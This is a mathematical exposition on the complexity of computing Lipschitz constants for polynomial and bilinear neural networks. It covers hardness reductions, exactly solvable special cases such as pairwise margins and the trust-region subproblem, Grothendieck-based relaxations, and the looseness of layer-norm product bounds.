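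Listing ten vertices is enough to show that a graph has a clique of size 10. It can be harder to give such short evidence that a polynomial network's constant reaches a threshold exactly, because the natural evidence is the most sensitive input, whose coordinates may be irrational numbers with no short description. If a small error is acceptable, a nearby rational point works just as well.

### Constant factors and the fall of the exponential time hypothesis

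An error of one part in a million in the bound on the Lipschitz constant has a negligible effect on a robustness certificate, but doubling the bound halves the certified radius. The important question is therefore whether a fast algorithm could always estimate the Lipschitz constant to within a constant factor.

Results on this question usually concern arbitrary three-way tensors, whose slices Aₖ need not be symmetric. They carry over exactly to bilinear layers, because the norm of every three-way tensor is the Lipschitz constant of some bilinear layer over the unit ball. For a tensor A, that layer takes the combined input (x, y) and outputs xᵀAₖy for each k. Its output on the unit ball is longest when x and y each have length 1/√2, so its largest output length is ½‖A‖ and its Lipschitz constant is ‖A‖.

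The main evidence that approximation within a constant factor is hard comes from quantum information. In the best separable state problem, the input describes a measuring device for a pair of quantum systems, and the task is to find the highest probability with which the device accepts when the systems are not entangled. This means maximizing Σₖ |xᵀAₖy|² over complex unit vectors x and y. Splitting every number into its real and imaginary parts turns the maximum into the squared spectral norm of a real tensor with each dimension doubled.

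Harrow and Montanaro (2010), in *Testing product states, quantum Merlin-Arthur games and tensor optimisation*, show that the tensor spectral norm, which they call the injective tensor norm, is hard to approximate even within constant factors. They start with 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each, and turn a formula of size n into a tensor whose dimension N is about 2^√n, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If the formula is satisfiable, the acceptance probability reaches 1; otherwise it stays below a smaller constant. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N and approximates the norm within a constant factor good enough to tell these cases apart would solve 3SAT in roughly 2^√n time.

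This contradicts the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but it does not contradict P ≠ NP, because writing down the tensor alone takes more than polynomial time. ETH, proposed in 1999, holds that 3SAT with n variables requires time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. Under ETH, the same argument excludes any constant-factor approximation algorithm with running time N^(o(log N)), where the exponent grows more slowly than log N.

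The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that solve 3SAT in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), where the exponent grows more slowly than n. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) also refutes ETH, using a tensor construction. Harrow and Montanaro's reduction is still correct, but the hardness conclusions that relied on ETH no longer follow from it.

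ETH can be replaced by an older and weaker hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that this hypothesis is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms are compatible with this, because n log log n/√log n exceeds n^(1−ε) for large n. The paper also proves a general rule for transferring lower bounds through reductions that take as long as 2^(n^α) for a fixed α < 1. Harrow and Montanaro's reduction takes about 2^√n steps, so the rule applies to it. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, this excludes constant-factor approximation in time N^((log N)^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0. The bound is slightly weaker than the old one but still excludes polynomial time.

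In August 2026, *A Simple Algorithm for Best Separable State* described the problem as NP-hard only for additive errors that shrink polynomially with the dimension. For constant factors, it still gave the ETH-based result as the best known lower bound, so whether approximation within some constant factor is NP-hard for three-way tensors appears to be open. The paper also notes that known algorithms are far from matching these lower bounds. A constant-factor approximation in quasipolynomial time, such as N^(log N), would settle a question about quantum proofs by placing the class QMA(2) inside exponential time.

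### Layers that only square

The problem remains difficult even for the simple layer f(x) = (Ax) ⊙ (Ax), which applies one matrix and squares each entry. Its output has length (Σᵢ (Ax)ᵢ⁴)^(1/2). Over unit vectors x, the maximum of this length is the square of the 2→4 norm of A, which is the maximum of (Σᵢ (Ax)ᵢ⁴)^(1/4) over the same vectors. The Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is twice that square. Harrow and Montanaro mention later work showing that the 2→4 norm is also hard to approximate.

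*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications* (2026) obtains an approximation within a factor of n^(1/8) for n inputs. Squaring this gives a factor of n^(1/4) for the Lipschitz constant, or about 5.3 for 784 inputs if we ignore constant factors. The method replaces the operator norm of certain n × n matrices with their Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. According to the paper, this replacement cannot give a better factor than n^(1/8). Certifying similar bounds for a family of norms closer to the operator norm would give a constant-factor approximation, but the analysis does not extend to those norms. The analysis also relies on a four-way tensor that is symmetric in all its slots, so it does not apply to the best separable state problem or to general bilinear layers.

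### A lower bound that grows with the dimension

For general tensors, even the best guaranteed approximation factors grow with the size of the network. Flattening the tensor into a matrix gives the simplest guarantee. Take a p × p × p tensor with matrix slices Bₖ, and let B(u) = Σₖ uₖBₖ for a unit vector u. The tensor's spectral norm is the largest operator norm of B(u) over all u. The largest Frobenius norm is easy to compute because it equals the operator norm of the tensor reshaped into a p × p² matrix. The Frobenius norm of a p × p matrix is at most √p times its operator norm, so flattening overestimates the spectral norm by a factor of at most √p. Each further slot can multiply this factor by another √p, which gives p^((d−2)/2) for a tensor with d slots.

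More elaborate methods improve this only by logarithmic factors. For a three-way tensor with unequal sides, the best known factor depends only on the shortest side ℓ, and Hu and colleagues report that it is of order √(ℓ/ln ℓ). A simple version of this is useful for classifiers with few labels. If a layer has ℓ outputs, the root of the sum of the squared slice norms, √(Σₖ ‖Bₖ‖²), lies between ‖B‖ and √ℓ·‖B‖. With ten outputs, it is at most 3.2 times too large, however many inputs the layer has.

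Tang and colleagues give evidence that growth with p is unavoidable. They consider symmetric tensors with d slots, which correspond to homogeneous polynomials of degree d with a single output, and conclude that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a factor much below

p^(d/4 − 1/2),

up to a power of log p. A symmetric three-way tensor is also the bilinear tensor of a layer with p inputs and p outputs, so for d = 3 the bound covers bilinear layers as well. There the conditional lower bound grows like p^(1/4) and the simple guarantee like p^(1/2). For two stacked bilinear layers with one output, where d = 4, the corresponding rates are p^(1/2) and p.

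Their argument turns a problem in statistics into a problem about norms:

1. A tester receives about ½p^(d−1) samples, each a list of p numbers. Either the samples are pure Gaussian noise, or they contain a faint non-Gaussian component along a hidden direction. A linear adjustment ensures that the covariances give nothing away.
2. The tester computes the sample cumulant tensor, a d-way array of statistics whose true value is zero for Gaussian data when d is at least 3. With high probability it lies within a distance r of the true tensor, measured in spectral norm.
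3. If the hidden component is present, the true tensor has a norm s that exceeds r by a factor of about p^(d/4−1/2), divided by (log p)^(9d/2).
4. An algorithm that approximated spectral norms within a factor smaller than s/(4r) could therefore tell the two cases apart.

If no fast algorithm can tell the two cases apart, no fast algorithm can approximate the norm that well. Tang and colleagues prove that polynomials in the data of degree up to a constant times (log p)² cannot reliably separate the cases. More precisely, they show that the part of the likelihood ratio that such polynomials can express has a bounded norm. This does not prove that the statistical problem is hard, but if a low-degree conjecture holds, it implies that no polynomial-time test can drive both of its error probabilities to zero.

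Conjectures of this type have predicted the limits of algorithms in many statistical problems, but their broad versions have failed. Tang and colleagues cite counterexamples from 2020 onwards, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2026) reports that one general formulation is false. Tang and colleagues therefore assume the conjecture only for their own family of cumulant problems. The counterexamples do not refute that narrow version, but they weaken the general case for believing it.

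Two results give some independent support for the exponent d/4−1/2. Polynomial-time algorithms achieve a factor of order p^(d/4−1/2) for tensors without negative entries, and sum-of-squares methods give the same rate when bounding the norms of random tensors. For tensors with entries of both signs, no known algorithm closes the gap between the two rates.

The logarithmic factor matters at realistic sizes. For d = 3 it is (log p)^13.5. With natural logarithms, p^(1/4) does not overtake it until p reaches about 10^134. The theorem describes how the best guarantee must eventually grow, but it gives no useful number for a layer with 784 inputs.

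### The comparison with ReLU networks

Computing the Lipschitz constant is also NP-hard for ReLU networks. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) credit Virmaux and Scaman (2018) with proving this for the Euclidean constant of a network with one hidden layer, and they extend the result to the other ℓp norms. With two hidden layers, even approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard, which they attribute to Jordan and Dimakis (2020) and to later work of their own.

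Approximating the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within a constant factor is NP-hard, because it would let us decide whether a ReLU network h with one hidden layer ever produces a positive output, which is itself NP-hard. If h is positive at the origin, the question is settled. Otherwise, applying one more ReLU to the output gives max(0, h), which is zero at the origin. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore zero if h is never positive, and positive if h is positive somewhere. Any approximation within a constant factor must distinguish zero from a positive number, so it would tell us which case holds.

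Such an argument does not work for polynomial networks. A polynomial's Lipschitz constant over a ball is zero only if the polynomial is constant, and we can test this with probability one by comparing its values at the origin and at one random point. A ReLU network can be flat almost everywhere and steep in one small region that is difficult to find, but a low-degree polynomial cannot. This may be partly why constant-factor NP-hardness is harder to prove for bilinear layers.

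A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many regions of its input space, so its Jacobian takes only finitely many values. With ℓ layers (counting the output layer), width n and D inputs, there are at most about n^((ℓ−1)D) regions, and checking them all gives the exact constant. One region where the Jacobian's norm reaches a given size is evidence that the constant is at least that size, and the region has a short description. The Jacobian of a nonlinear polynomial network varies continuously, so there is no finite list of values to check.

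Enumeration takes polynomial time when D is fixed, but the exponent grows with D. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the constant is W[1]-hard with respect to D, even with one hidden layer. Under a standard assumption of parameterized complexity, this rules out an algorithm whose running time is some function of D times a polynomial in the network size whose exponent does not depend on D. Adding layers moves the problem to higher levels of the hierarchy that includes W[1].

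Assuming ETH, they further conclude that enumeration is essentially optimal. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still gives a weaker bound, that no algorithm for all D can run in time n^(D^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. This follows because their reduction turns the problem of finding a clique of k vertices into a network whose input dimension is proportional to k, and 3SAT translates into clique problems with k growing as a power of the formula size. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on ETH.

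### What hardness leaves open for one trained network

All these theorems concern algorithms that must succeed on every network of a given type as the size grows. They do not determine how long it takes to find the constant of one particular network. The layer with 250,000 products belongs to a family for which the problem is NP-hard, but its constant can be derived in one line. If the two groups of inputs have squared lengths a and b with a + b = 1, the squared output length is ab, which is at most ¼, so L = 1.

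The constant of a trained network may well be easier to compute or approximate than in the worst case, because training is not designed to encode a clique problem in the weights. None of the results above proves that it is easier. The argument of Tang and colleagues also suggests that hard cases need not be contrived, since their difficult tensors come from noisy data rather than specially designed graphs.

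Comparing a lower bound from a search over inputs with an upper bound from a relaxation of the maximization problem shows how precisely the constant is known for a given network. If the search gives 4.0 and the relaxation gives 4.1, the constant is known to within 2.5%, even if the problem is hard in the worst case. If the relaxation instead gives 40, either bound could be far from the true constant, although Hu and colleagues note that the usual iterative searches work well in practice.

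## Which polynomial networks have an easily computed constant?

The clique reduction needs a bilinear layer with many outputs. With a single output, the layer is one quadratic form xᵀAx with a symmetric matrix A, and its Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius R is 2R‖A‖. Because A is symmetric, ‖A‖ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, which standard software computes in well under a second for 784 inputs.

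### The difference of two outputs

A classifier has several outputs, but its decision depends only on the differences between them. In a bilinear layer without biases, the margin of class c over class j is

f_c(x) − f_j(x) = xᵀ(B_c − B_j)x.

This is again a single quadratic form, so its exact constant is 2R‖B_c − B_j‖. Ten classes have 45 pairs, and each pair needs one eigenvalue computation. These pairwise constants are enough to certify a prediction, as Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) note in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*.

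The constant of the whole output vector is harder to compute because it is the largest value of 2R‖Σₖ uₖBₖ‖ over all unit vectors u. For a pair of classes, u is fixed, with 1/√2 in position c, −1/√2 in position j and zeros elsewhere. A pairwise constant is therefore at most √2 times the constant of the whole vector, and it can be smaller. In the example network, B₁ − B₂ has eigenvalues 1/√2, 0 and −1/√2, so the margin x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ has constant √2 ≈ 1.414 over the unit ball. Multiplying the constant of the whole vector, 2/√3, by √2 gives a looser bound of 1.633. For a one-layer classifier, the pairwise constants are thus both easier to compute and better to use.

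The eigenvectors are also informative. Pearce and colleagues studied a bilinear classifier that outputs "true" when a digit image, or its negative, resembles a fixed target image. The matrix for the margin, "true" minus "false", has one large positive eigenvalue, and the rest are close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue recovers the target, which is the pattern that moves the margin most.

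That classifier has biases, which add a linear term to the margin. For xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, the gradient is 2Ax + b, and the constant is the largest length of this vector over the ball. An eigenvalue alone no longer gives the constant, but the squared length is a quadratic function of x, and optimizing one quadratic over a ball is tractable even when the quadratic is not convex.

The constant is no longer easy to compute once the network has a second bilinear layer. The margin then has degree four, and computing the constant is already NP-hard for a single output of degree three.

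### The worst margin in a ball around one input

The same kind of optimization finds the exact worst margin near a given input x₀. Let A = B_c − B_j, and let m₀ be the margin at x₀. After a perturbation δ, the margin is

m(δ) = δᵀAδ + 2gᵀδ + m₀, where g = Ax₀.

The task is to minimize m over all δ of length at most ε. Numerical analysts call this the trust-region subproblem, because trust-region methods minimize a complicated function by repeatedly minimizing a quadratic approximation over a small ball.

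If A has a negative eigenvalue, m is not convex, and a downhill search may stop at a local minimum. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan (2016), in *A Second-Order Cone Based Approach for Solving the Trust-Region Subproblem*, replace m with a convex function that has the same minimum. Let λ < 0 be the smallest eigenvalue of A, and define

m̃(δ) = m(δ) + λ(ε² − ‖δ‖²).

1. The quadratic part of m̃ has the matrix A − λI, whose eigenvalues are all at least zero. So m̃ is convex.
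2. The added term is negative inside the ball and zero on its surface. The minimum of m̃ is therefore never above the minimum of m.
3. Suppose m̃ has a minimizer in the interior. Let v be an eigenvector of A for λ. Since (A − λI)v = 0, m̃ changes linearly along v, and at an interior minimum the slope must be zero. We can then walk along v to the surface without changing m̃, and on the surface m̃ = m. The two minima are equal.

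The method computes one smallest eigenvalue and solves one convex minimization over a ball. Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan show that, up to constant factors, these steps together take no more computation than the eigenvalue alone. Many older iterative methods run into numerical trouble in the "hard case", when g is nearly perpendicular to the eigenvectors for λ, but the convex version needs no special treatment there.

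If the example network is used as a three-class classifier, its scores at x₀ = (½, ½, 0) are ¼, 0 and 0, so class 1 leads each of the others by 0.25. Within a distance of 0.2 of x₀, the smallest margin over class 2 is about 0.101, at the input (0.368, 0.427, 0.132). By symmetry, the smallest margin over class 3 is the same, so no perturbation of size 0.2 or less changes the prediction. The pairwise constant √2 is too large to prove this, since it allows the margin to fall by as much as 0.283, which is more than the initial lead of 0.25.

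Real inputs often have limits, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. Ignoring these limits still gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but the worst perturbation may then produce an impossible image. Adding the limits as constraints can make the computation inexact. One result that Ho-Nguyen and Kılınç-Karzan cite gives an exact semidefinite program, a type of convex problem over matrices, for any number of linear constraints if their boundaries do not cross inside the ball. An image with a black background violates this condition because the boundaries for all its black pixels cross at x₀.

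### Few outputs or few inputs

When the constant of the whole output vector is what matters, a small number of outputs still helps. With two outputs, every unit vector u has the form (cos θ, sin θ), so

‖B‖ = max over θ of ‖cos θ · B₁ + sin θ · B₂‖.

This function of θ can have several local maxima, so we evaluate it on a grid of angles. The grid only needs to cover angles from 0 to π, because θ and θ + π give the same norm. If we try q equally spaced angles, one of them lies within π/(2q) of the best angle, and the norm there is at least cos(π/(2q)) times the maximum. Dividing the largest value on the grid by this cosine gives a guaranteed upper bound. With 100 angles, this bound is at most about 0.012% too high.

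If the example network had only its first two outputs, x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, the norm would be ½ at every angle and the constant over the unit ball would be 1. With the third output, the directions form a sphere instead of a circle, and the norm is still ½ along each axis but rises to 0.577 at u = (1, 1, 1)/√3.

Hu and colleagues extend the search to ℓ outputs with a grid of latitudes and longitudes on the sphere. For a relative error τ, the number of matrix norms to compute grows like (1/τ)^((ℓ−1)/2), multiplied by a factor that also increases with ℓ. The following table lists the number of norms given by their formula for an error of 1%, along with the processor times they measured on random tensors with 50 × 50 slices.

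| Outputs | Matrix norms for 1% error | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 0.09 seconds |
| 3 | 247 | 2.4 seconds |
| 4 | about 7,100 | 99 seconds |
| 5 | about 240,000 | 37 minutes |
| 6 | about 9.5 million | none reported |
| 7 | about 410 million | none reported |
| 10 | about 50 trillion | none reported |

The guarantee is somewhat pessimistic. On tensors whose norm was known in advance, the actual error was about a third of the guaranteed error. Even allowing for this, the method is far from feasible for a ten-label classifier. The number of inputs hardly matters, because it affects only the amount of computation each matrix norm takes.

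For any fixed ℓ, Hu and colleagues also prove a stronger result, in which the running time is polynomial in the number of correct digits, not just in 1/τ. They express the condition ‖B‖² ≥ α as a system of ℓ + 2 homogeneous quadratic equations whose solution must lie on a sphere. Barvinok's algorithm decides whether such a system has a solution, and bisection on α then finds the norm. The algorithm takes p^O(q²) steps for p variables and q equations. With ten outputs, q is 12 and the exponent is of the order of 144, and Hu and colleagues state that nobody can implement the method in practice.

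These results depend on the number of independent output directions. If a layer has 1,000 outputs but only three hidden units, its outputs always lie in a three-dimensional subspace. Rotating the output coordinates turns it into a layer with three outputs and the same Euclidean Lipschitz constant.

Having few inputs helps in the same way, because for a network without biases we can search the unit inputs x for the longest output. With two inputs, the unit sphere is a circle, and the squared output length is a trigonometric polynomial in one angle, whose maximum we can find from the roots of its derivative. This works at any degree. Hu and colleagues report that Friedland and Wang proved that, for a single output and any fixed number of inputs, the computation takes time polynomial in the degree. However, the degree doubles with every stacked bilinear layer.

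Having few outputs does not help in this way with deep networks, because Hu and colleagues' theorem applies only when at most two slots of the tensor are large. A single bilinear layer has two input slots, but a stack of two layers has four.

### Orthogonal weights and non-negative weights

Some tensors have an easily computed norm because of their structure and not their size. Consider a layer that squares its hidden units,

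f(x) = Σₐ pₐ(wₐᵀx)²,

where pₐ is column a of P and the vectors wₐ are orthonormal, meaning that they have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. For a unit input, the squares (wₐᵀx)² add up to at most 1. The output is therefore never longer than the longest column pₐ, and x = wₐ attains this length. The constant over a ball of radius R is 2R · maxₐ‖pₐ‖, with no search at all.

This layer belongs to a class of orthogonally decomposable tensors that Hu and colleagues use as test cases. Such a tensor is a sum of terms λᵢ xᵢ ⊗ yᵢ ⊗ zᵢ, where xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ are unit vectors and ⊗ combines them into a three-way array. Any two terms have perpendicular vectors in the third slot and in at least one of the other two. The tensor's spectral norm is then the largest λᵢ, and the matrix made by reshaping the tensor along the third slot has the same spectral norm.

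Products of different inputs also have an easily computed constant if no input appears twice. The layer (x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆) has constant 1 over the unit ball, the same as each product alone. In the example network, each input appears in two products, and the constant is 1.155. Ordinary training does not produce orthogonal weights, so a designer has to impose them to use this shortcut.

Restricting the weights to be non-negative does not remove the hardness in the Euclidean norm, since the layers in the clique reduction have only zeros and ones as weights. Non-negative weights do guarantee that some worst input is non-negative, because replacing every xᵢ with |xᵢ| never shortens the output. But the squares of the coordinates must still add up to a fixed total, so raising one coordinate means lowering others.

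On a cube there is no such trade-off. If every input lies between −R and R and we measure changes in the ℓ∞ norm, the corner where all inputs equal R maximizes every partial derivative at once. For a network of degree d with non-negative weights and no biases, the ℓ∞ constant is

d · R^(d−1) · maxₖ fₖ(1, …, 1),

which takes a single run of the network, however deep it is. For the example network with R = 1, this again gives 2. The shortcut does not extend to pairwise margins, because subtracting one score from another brings in negative coefficients.

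### Changing each coordinate by a fixed amount

With coefficients of both signs, the ℓ∞ norm makes even one quadratic output hard. At an input x, a perturbation whose entries are at most t in size changes xᵀAx by up to 2t times the sum of the absolute entries of Ax, to first order. This sum is largest at a corner of the cube, so the constant is

L = 2R‖A‖_{∞→1},

where ‖A‖_{∞→1} is the largest value of yᵀAx over vectors x and y whose entries are all +1 or −1. In the Euclidean case, x and y range over a sphere and an eigenvalue gives the answer. Here they range over the corners of a cube, and 784 inputs give 2⁷⁸⁴ choices for x alone.

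Wang, Prakriya and Jha cite a proof by Alon and Naor that computing this norm is NP-hard. The proof starts from Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. It also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the norm arbitrarily closely. These results are for arbitrary matrices, but they also apply to quadratic outputs, because for any matrix C, the output zᵀCw with combined input (z, w) has a symmetric matrix whose ∞→1 norm equals that of C.

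One way around the problem would be to use the eigenvalue anyway, since ‖A‖_{∞→1} is at most n‖A‖ for n inputs. For a matrix with a single nonzero entry, however, this bound is n times too large. A semidefinite program does much better. It replaces each sign by a unit vector, in any number of dimensions, and each product of signs by an inner product, so that it maximizes

Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩.

Signs are one-dimensional unit vectors, so the result is never below the true norm. Grothendieck's inequality guarantees that it is also at most K_G times the true norm, where K_G is a constant that doesn't depend on the matrix or its size.

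Consider the output x₁² + 2x₁x₂ − x₂², whose gradient is 2Ax with A = [1 1; 1 −1]. For every choice of signs for x, the absolute values of the entries of Ax sum to 2, so the exact constant over the square with entries between −1 and 1 is 4. The relaxation replaces the signs with unit vectors. Vectors in the plane at angles of 45 and 135 degrees to one another raise the sum from 2 to 2√2, which gives an upper bound of 5.66, or 1.41 times the exact constant.

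Krivine's 1977 proof that K_G is below 1.783 turns the vectors back into signs. A random plane through the origin divides the space, and each vector gets +1 or −1 according to its side. For two unit vectors with inner product t, the average product of the signs is (2/π) arcsin t. Because the arcsine is not proportional to t, this would distort terms with positive and negative Aᵢⱼ differently. Krivine avoids this by first replacing uᵢ and vⱼ with new unit vectors whose inner product is sin(c⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩), which is possible for c = ln(1 + √2). The arcsine then cancels the sine, and the average product becomes (2c/π)⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩ for every pair. On average the signs therefore achieve 2c/π ≈ 0.561 of the relaxed value, so some choice of signs does at least as well. This gives K_G ≤ π/(2c) ≈ 1.7822.

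Krivine conjectured that this value was exact, but Braverman, Makarychev and colleagues (2011) disproved this in *The Grothendieck constant is strictly smaller than Krivine's bound*. The best lower bound was still about 1.677 in mid-2026, according to Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), who raised it to 1.7135 with an AI research system in *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant*. In October 2026, Heilman, Jones and Malavolta (2026), in *Primal/Dual Method for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that K_G lies between 1.773 and 1.7799, and Peng (2026), in *Certified Fourier rounding for the real Grothendieck inequality*, proved an upper bound of 1.77987164. These refinements make little difference to a Lipschitz bound, because the guaranteed limit on the bound's looseness has fallen by only about 0.1% since Krivine.

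If A has no negative eigenvalues, the ratio is at most π/2 ≈ 1.571, a smaller constant that Heilman and colleagues attribute to Grothendieck.

No fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below K_G for all matrices unless P = NP. Wang, Prakriya and Jha attribute this result to Raghavendra and Steurer, who proved it in 2009 assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximately solve certain systems of constraints. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a certificate in the proof-checking language Lean. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes the proof as a polynomial-time reduction from 3SAT to unique games, so the extra assumption is no longer necessary.

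Having several outputs adds no difficulty in this setting if we also measure output changes in the ℓ∞ norm. The constant of the whole output vector is then the largest of the constants of its entries, and the relaxation estimates it to within the same factor of 1.78. In the Euclidean norm, the best known guarantee for a whole output vector gets worse as the layer grows. A bilinear layer with many outputs is therefore easier to bound in the ℓ∞ norm, even though the constant of a single output is harder to compute in that norm.

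The exact method for finding the worst margin around one input works in the Euclidean norm but does not work in the ℓ∞ norm, where the ball is a cube. Minimizing a quadratic over a cube is NP-hard, because Max-Cut is a special case. The method makes the quadratic convex by adding a term that vanishes on the surface of the Euclidean ball, where every point is at distance ε from the center. On the surface of a cube, that distance ranges from ε at the middle of a face to ε√n at a corner, so the term does not vanish everywhere.

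## How loose is the product of layer norms?

Most polynomial networks of practical size have many outputs or several layers, so the exact methods for small or specially structured networks do not apply to them. An upper bound based on the norms of the weight matrices still takes little computation at any size. For networks with activation functions, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also describes the product of the layers' operator norms as arguably the most popular Lipschitz bound for large networks. Power iteration estimates each norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so a strict certificate needs a small upward correction.

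### The bound for one layer

For a bilinear layer f(x) = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)), the product rule gives

J(x) = P (diag(Vx) W + diag(Wx) V),

where diag(a) is the matrix with the vector a on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The norm of diag(Vx) is the largest absolute entry of Vx, which is at most ‖Vx‖ and therefore at most ‖V‖ on the unit ball. Each of the two terms thus contributes at most ‖P‖‖W‖‖V‖, and

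L ≤ 2 ‖P‖ ‖W‖ ‖V‖.

The bound over a ball of radius R is R times the bound over the unit ball. In the example network f(x) = (x₁x₂, x₂x₃, x₃x₁), P and W are identity matrices and V is a cyclic shift. All three have norm 1, so the bound over the unit ball is 2. The true constant there is 1.155, so the looseness (the ratio of the bound to the true constant) is about 1.73.

### The bounds for CCP and NCP networks

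Zhu and colleagues extend this argument to higher degrees. A CCP network of degree d, f(z) = C((U₁z) ⊙ … ⊙ (U_d z)), has d factors, so the product rule gives d terms. In each term one factor contributes its matrix Uᵢ, and the others contribute the entries of Uⱼz, which are at most ‖Uⱼ‖ in size. The d terms have the same bound, and

L ≤ d ‖C‖ ‖U₁‖ ‖U₂‖ ⋯ ‖U_d‖.

For an NCP network, where hᵢ = (Aᵢz) ⊙ (Sᵢhᵢ₋₁), the proof goes one step at a time. Let πᵢ be the product of the norms ‖A‖‖S‖ over the first i steps. The hidden vector hᵢ has length at most πᵢ. If Jᵢ is its Jacobian, the product rule gives

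‖Jᵢ‖ ≤ ‖Aᵢ‖ ‖Sᵢ‖ (‖Jᵢ₋₁‖ + πᵢ₋₁).

If ‖Jᵢ₋₁‖ is at most (i − 1)πᵢ₋₁, it follows that ‖Jᵢ‖ is at most iπᵢ. After d steps,

L ≤ d ‖C‖ · ‖A₁‖‖S₁‖ · ‖A₂‖‖S₂‖ ⋯ ‖A_d‖‖S_d‖,

where S₁ stands for the fixed vector s in the first step.

Both theorems hold in every ℓp norm, over the unit ball of that norm. Zhu and colleagues use the ℓ∞ norm in their main text, so each matrix norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. They also show that the ℓ∞ norm of a convolution equals that of its reshaped kernel, so it can be computed without writing out the large matrix that represents the convolution.

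The choice of norm matters when the network has biases. The theorems require the extended input z = (x, 1) to lie in the unit ball. In the ℓ∞ norm, this holds whenever every entry of x is between −1 and 1. In the Euclidean norm, the appended 1 alone gives z a length of 1, so z lies outside the unit ball unless x is zero. For x in a Euclidean ball of radius R, the CCP bound needs an extra factor of (R² + 1)^((d−1)/2), which is about 2.8 for R = 1 and degree four.

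The recursive form of CCP, which adds yᵢ₋₁ back at each step, causes a larger problem. In the compact form, this addition becomes a column of ones in every matrix after the first. With 99 hidden units, the column has 100 ones, counting the row that carries the constant, and its Euclidean length is 10. If a degree-four network of this kind has zero learned weights in its last three multiplications, and its input and output matrices have norm 1, then the network is linear with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The Euclidean formula nevertheless gives 4 · 10³ = 4,000, even before the correction for the domain. In the ℓ∞ norm, the same three matrices have norm 1, and if the input and output matrices do too, the bound is 4.

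Zhu and colleagues write that their bounds "might not be the tightest" and call tighter methods for polynomial networks a promising research direction. They explain that existing tighter methods would need non-trivial adaptation to handle these networks.

### Factors that peak at different inputs

The bound treats every factor as if it reached its maximum at the same input. For a single hidden unit (wᵀx)(vᵀx), we can calculate the cost of this assumption exactly. If θ is the angle between w and v, the Lipschitz constant over the unit ball is

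‖w‖ ‖v‖ (1 + |cos θ|),

while the product bound is 2‖w‖‖v‖. The bound is exact if w and v are parallel, as in a squared unit, and twice too large if they are perpendicular, as in x₁x₂. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a unit with random weights usually has a looseness close to 2.

In the worst case, the product bound loosens quickly as the degree grows. *A proof of the strong Gaussian product inequality conjecture* (Ouimet and Greaves, 2026) derives the exact worst case from an inequality about Gaussian variables. On the unit ball, the largest value of a product of n linear functions is at least n^(−n/2) times the product of their norms, and perpendicular functions reach this minimum. Martínez and Ortega-Moreno had already proved this by another route in 2026. The constant of a homogeneous polynomial of degree n is n times its largest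 output, so for a single hidden unit the product bound is at most n^(n/2) times too large. This factor is 2 for a bilinear unit, 16 for degree four and 100,000 for degree ten.

For other norms, *Polarization problems and Coxeter systems* (2026) gives a universal limit of nⁿ in place of n^(n/2). For n = 2 this limit is 4, and the polynomial x₁² − x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) reaches it in the ℓ∞ norm, because both factors have norm 2 and their product never exceeds 1 in absolute value on the square. The polynomial's Lipschitz constant on the square is also 4, attained at the corners, while the product bound is 2 · 2 · 2 = 8.

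The product bound is looser for a layer with many hidden units, because the derivation replaces the largest entry of Vx with the length of the whole vector. For example, in the layer that multiplies each of 500 inputs by each of 500 others, each input appears in 500 rows of its matrix, so W and V both have norm √500 ≈ 22.4. With P equal to the identity, the product bound is 1,000, but the true constant is 1.

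Much of this loss is easy to avoid. Let r(V) be the length of the longest row of V. No entry of Vx exceeds r(V) when x is a unit vector, so the output is never longer than ‖P‖‖W‖r(V). The Lipschitz constant of a layer without biases is twice its largest output length, which gives

L ≤ 2 ‖P‖ ‖W‖ r(V),

and the same holds with W and V exchanged. Row lengths cost almost nothing to compute, and r(V) is never larger than ‖V‖. For the 250,000 products, the bound falls from 1,000 to about 45. It is still 2 for the example network, whose matrices have rows as long as their norms.

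### Hidden units that cancel

Norms contain no information about signs, so the product bound cannot register that one hidden unit undoes another. The difference

(wᵀx)(vᵀx) − (vᵀx)(wᵀx)

is zero for every x. As a layer, it has rows w and v in W, the same rows in the opposite order in V, and P = (1, −1). If w and v are perpendicular unit vectors, W and V have norm 1, P has norm √2, and the product bound is 2.83. The looseness is infinite.

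Partial cancellation is more realistic. Changing P to (1, −0.9) leaves a tenth of the first product, with a true constant of 0.1. The bound only falls from 2.83 to 2.69, which is about 27 times the true constant.

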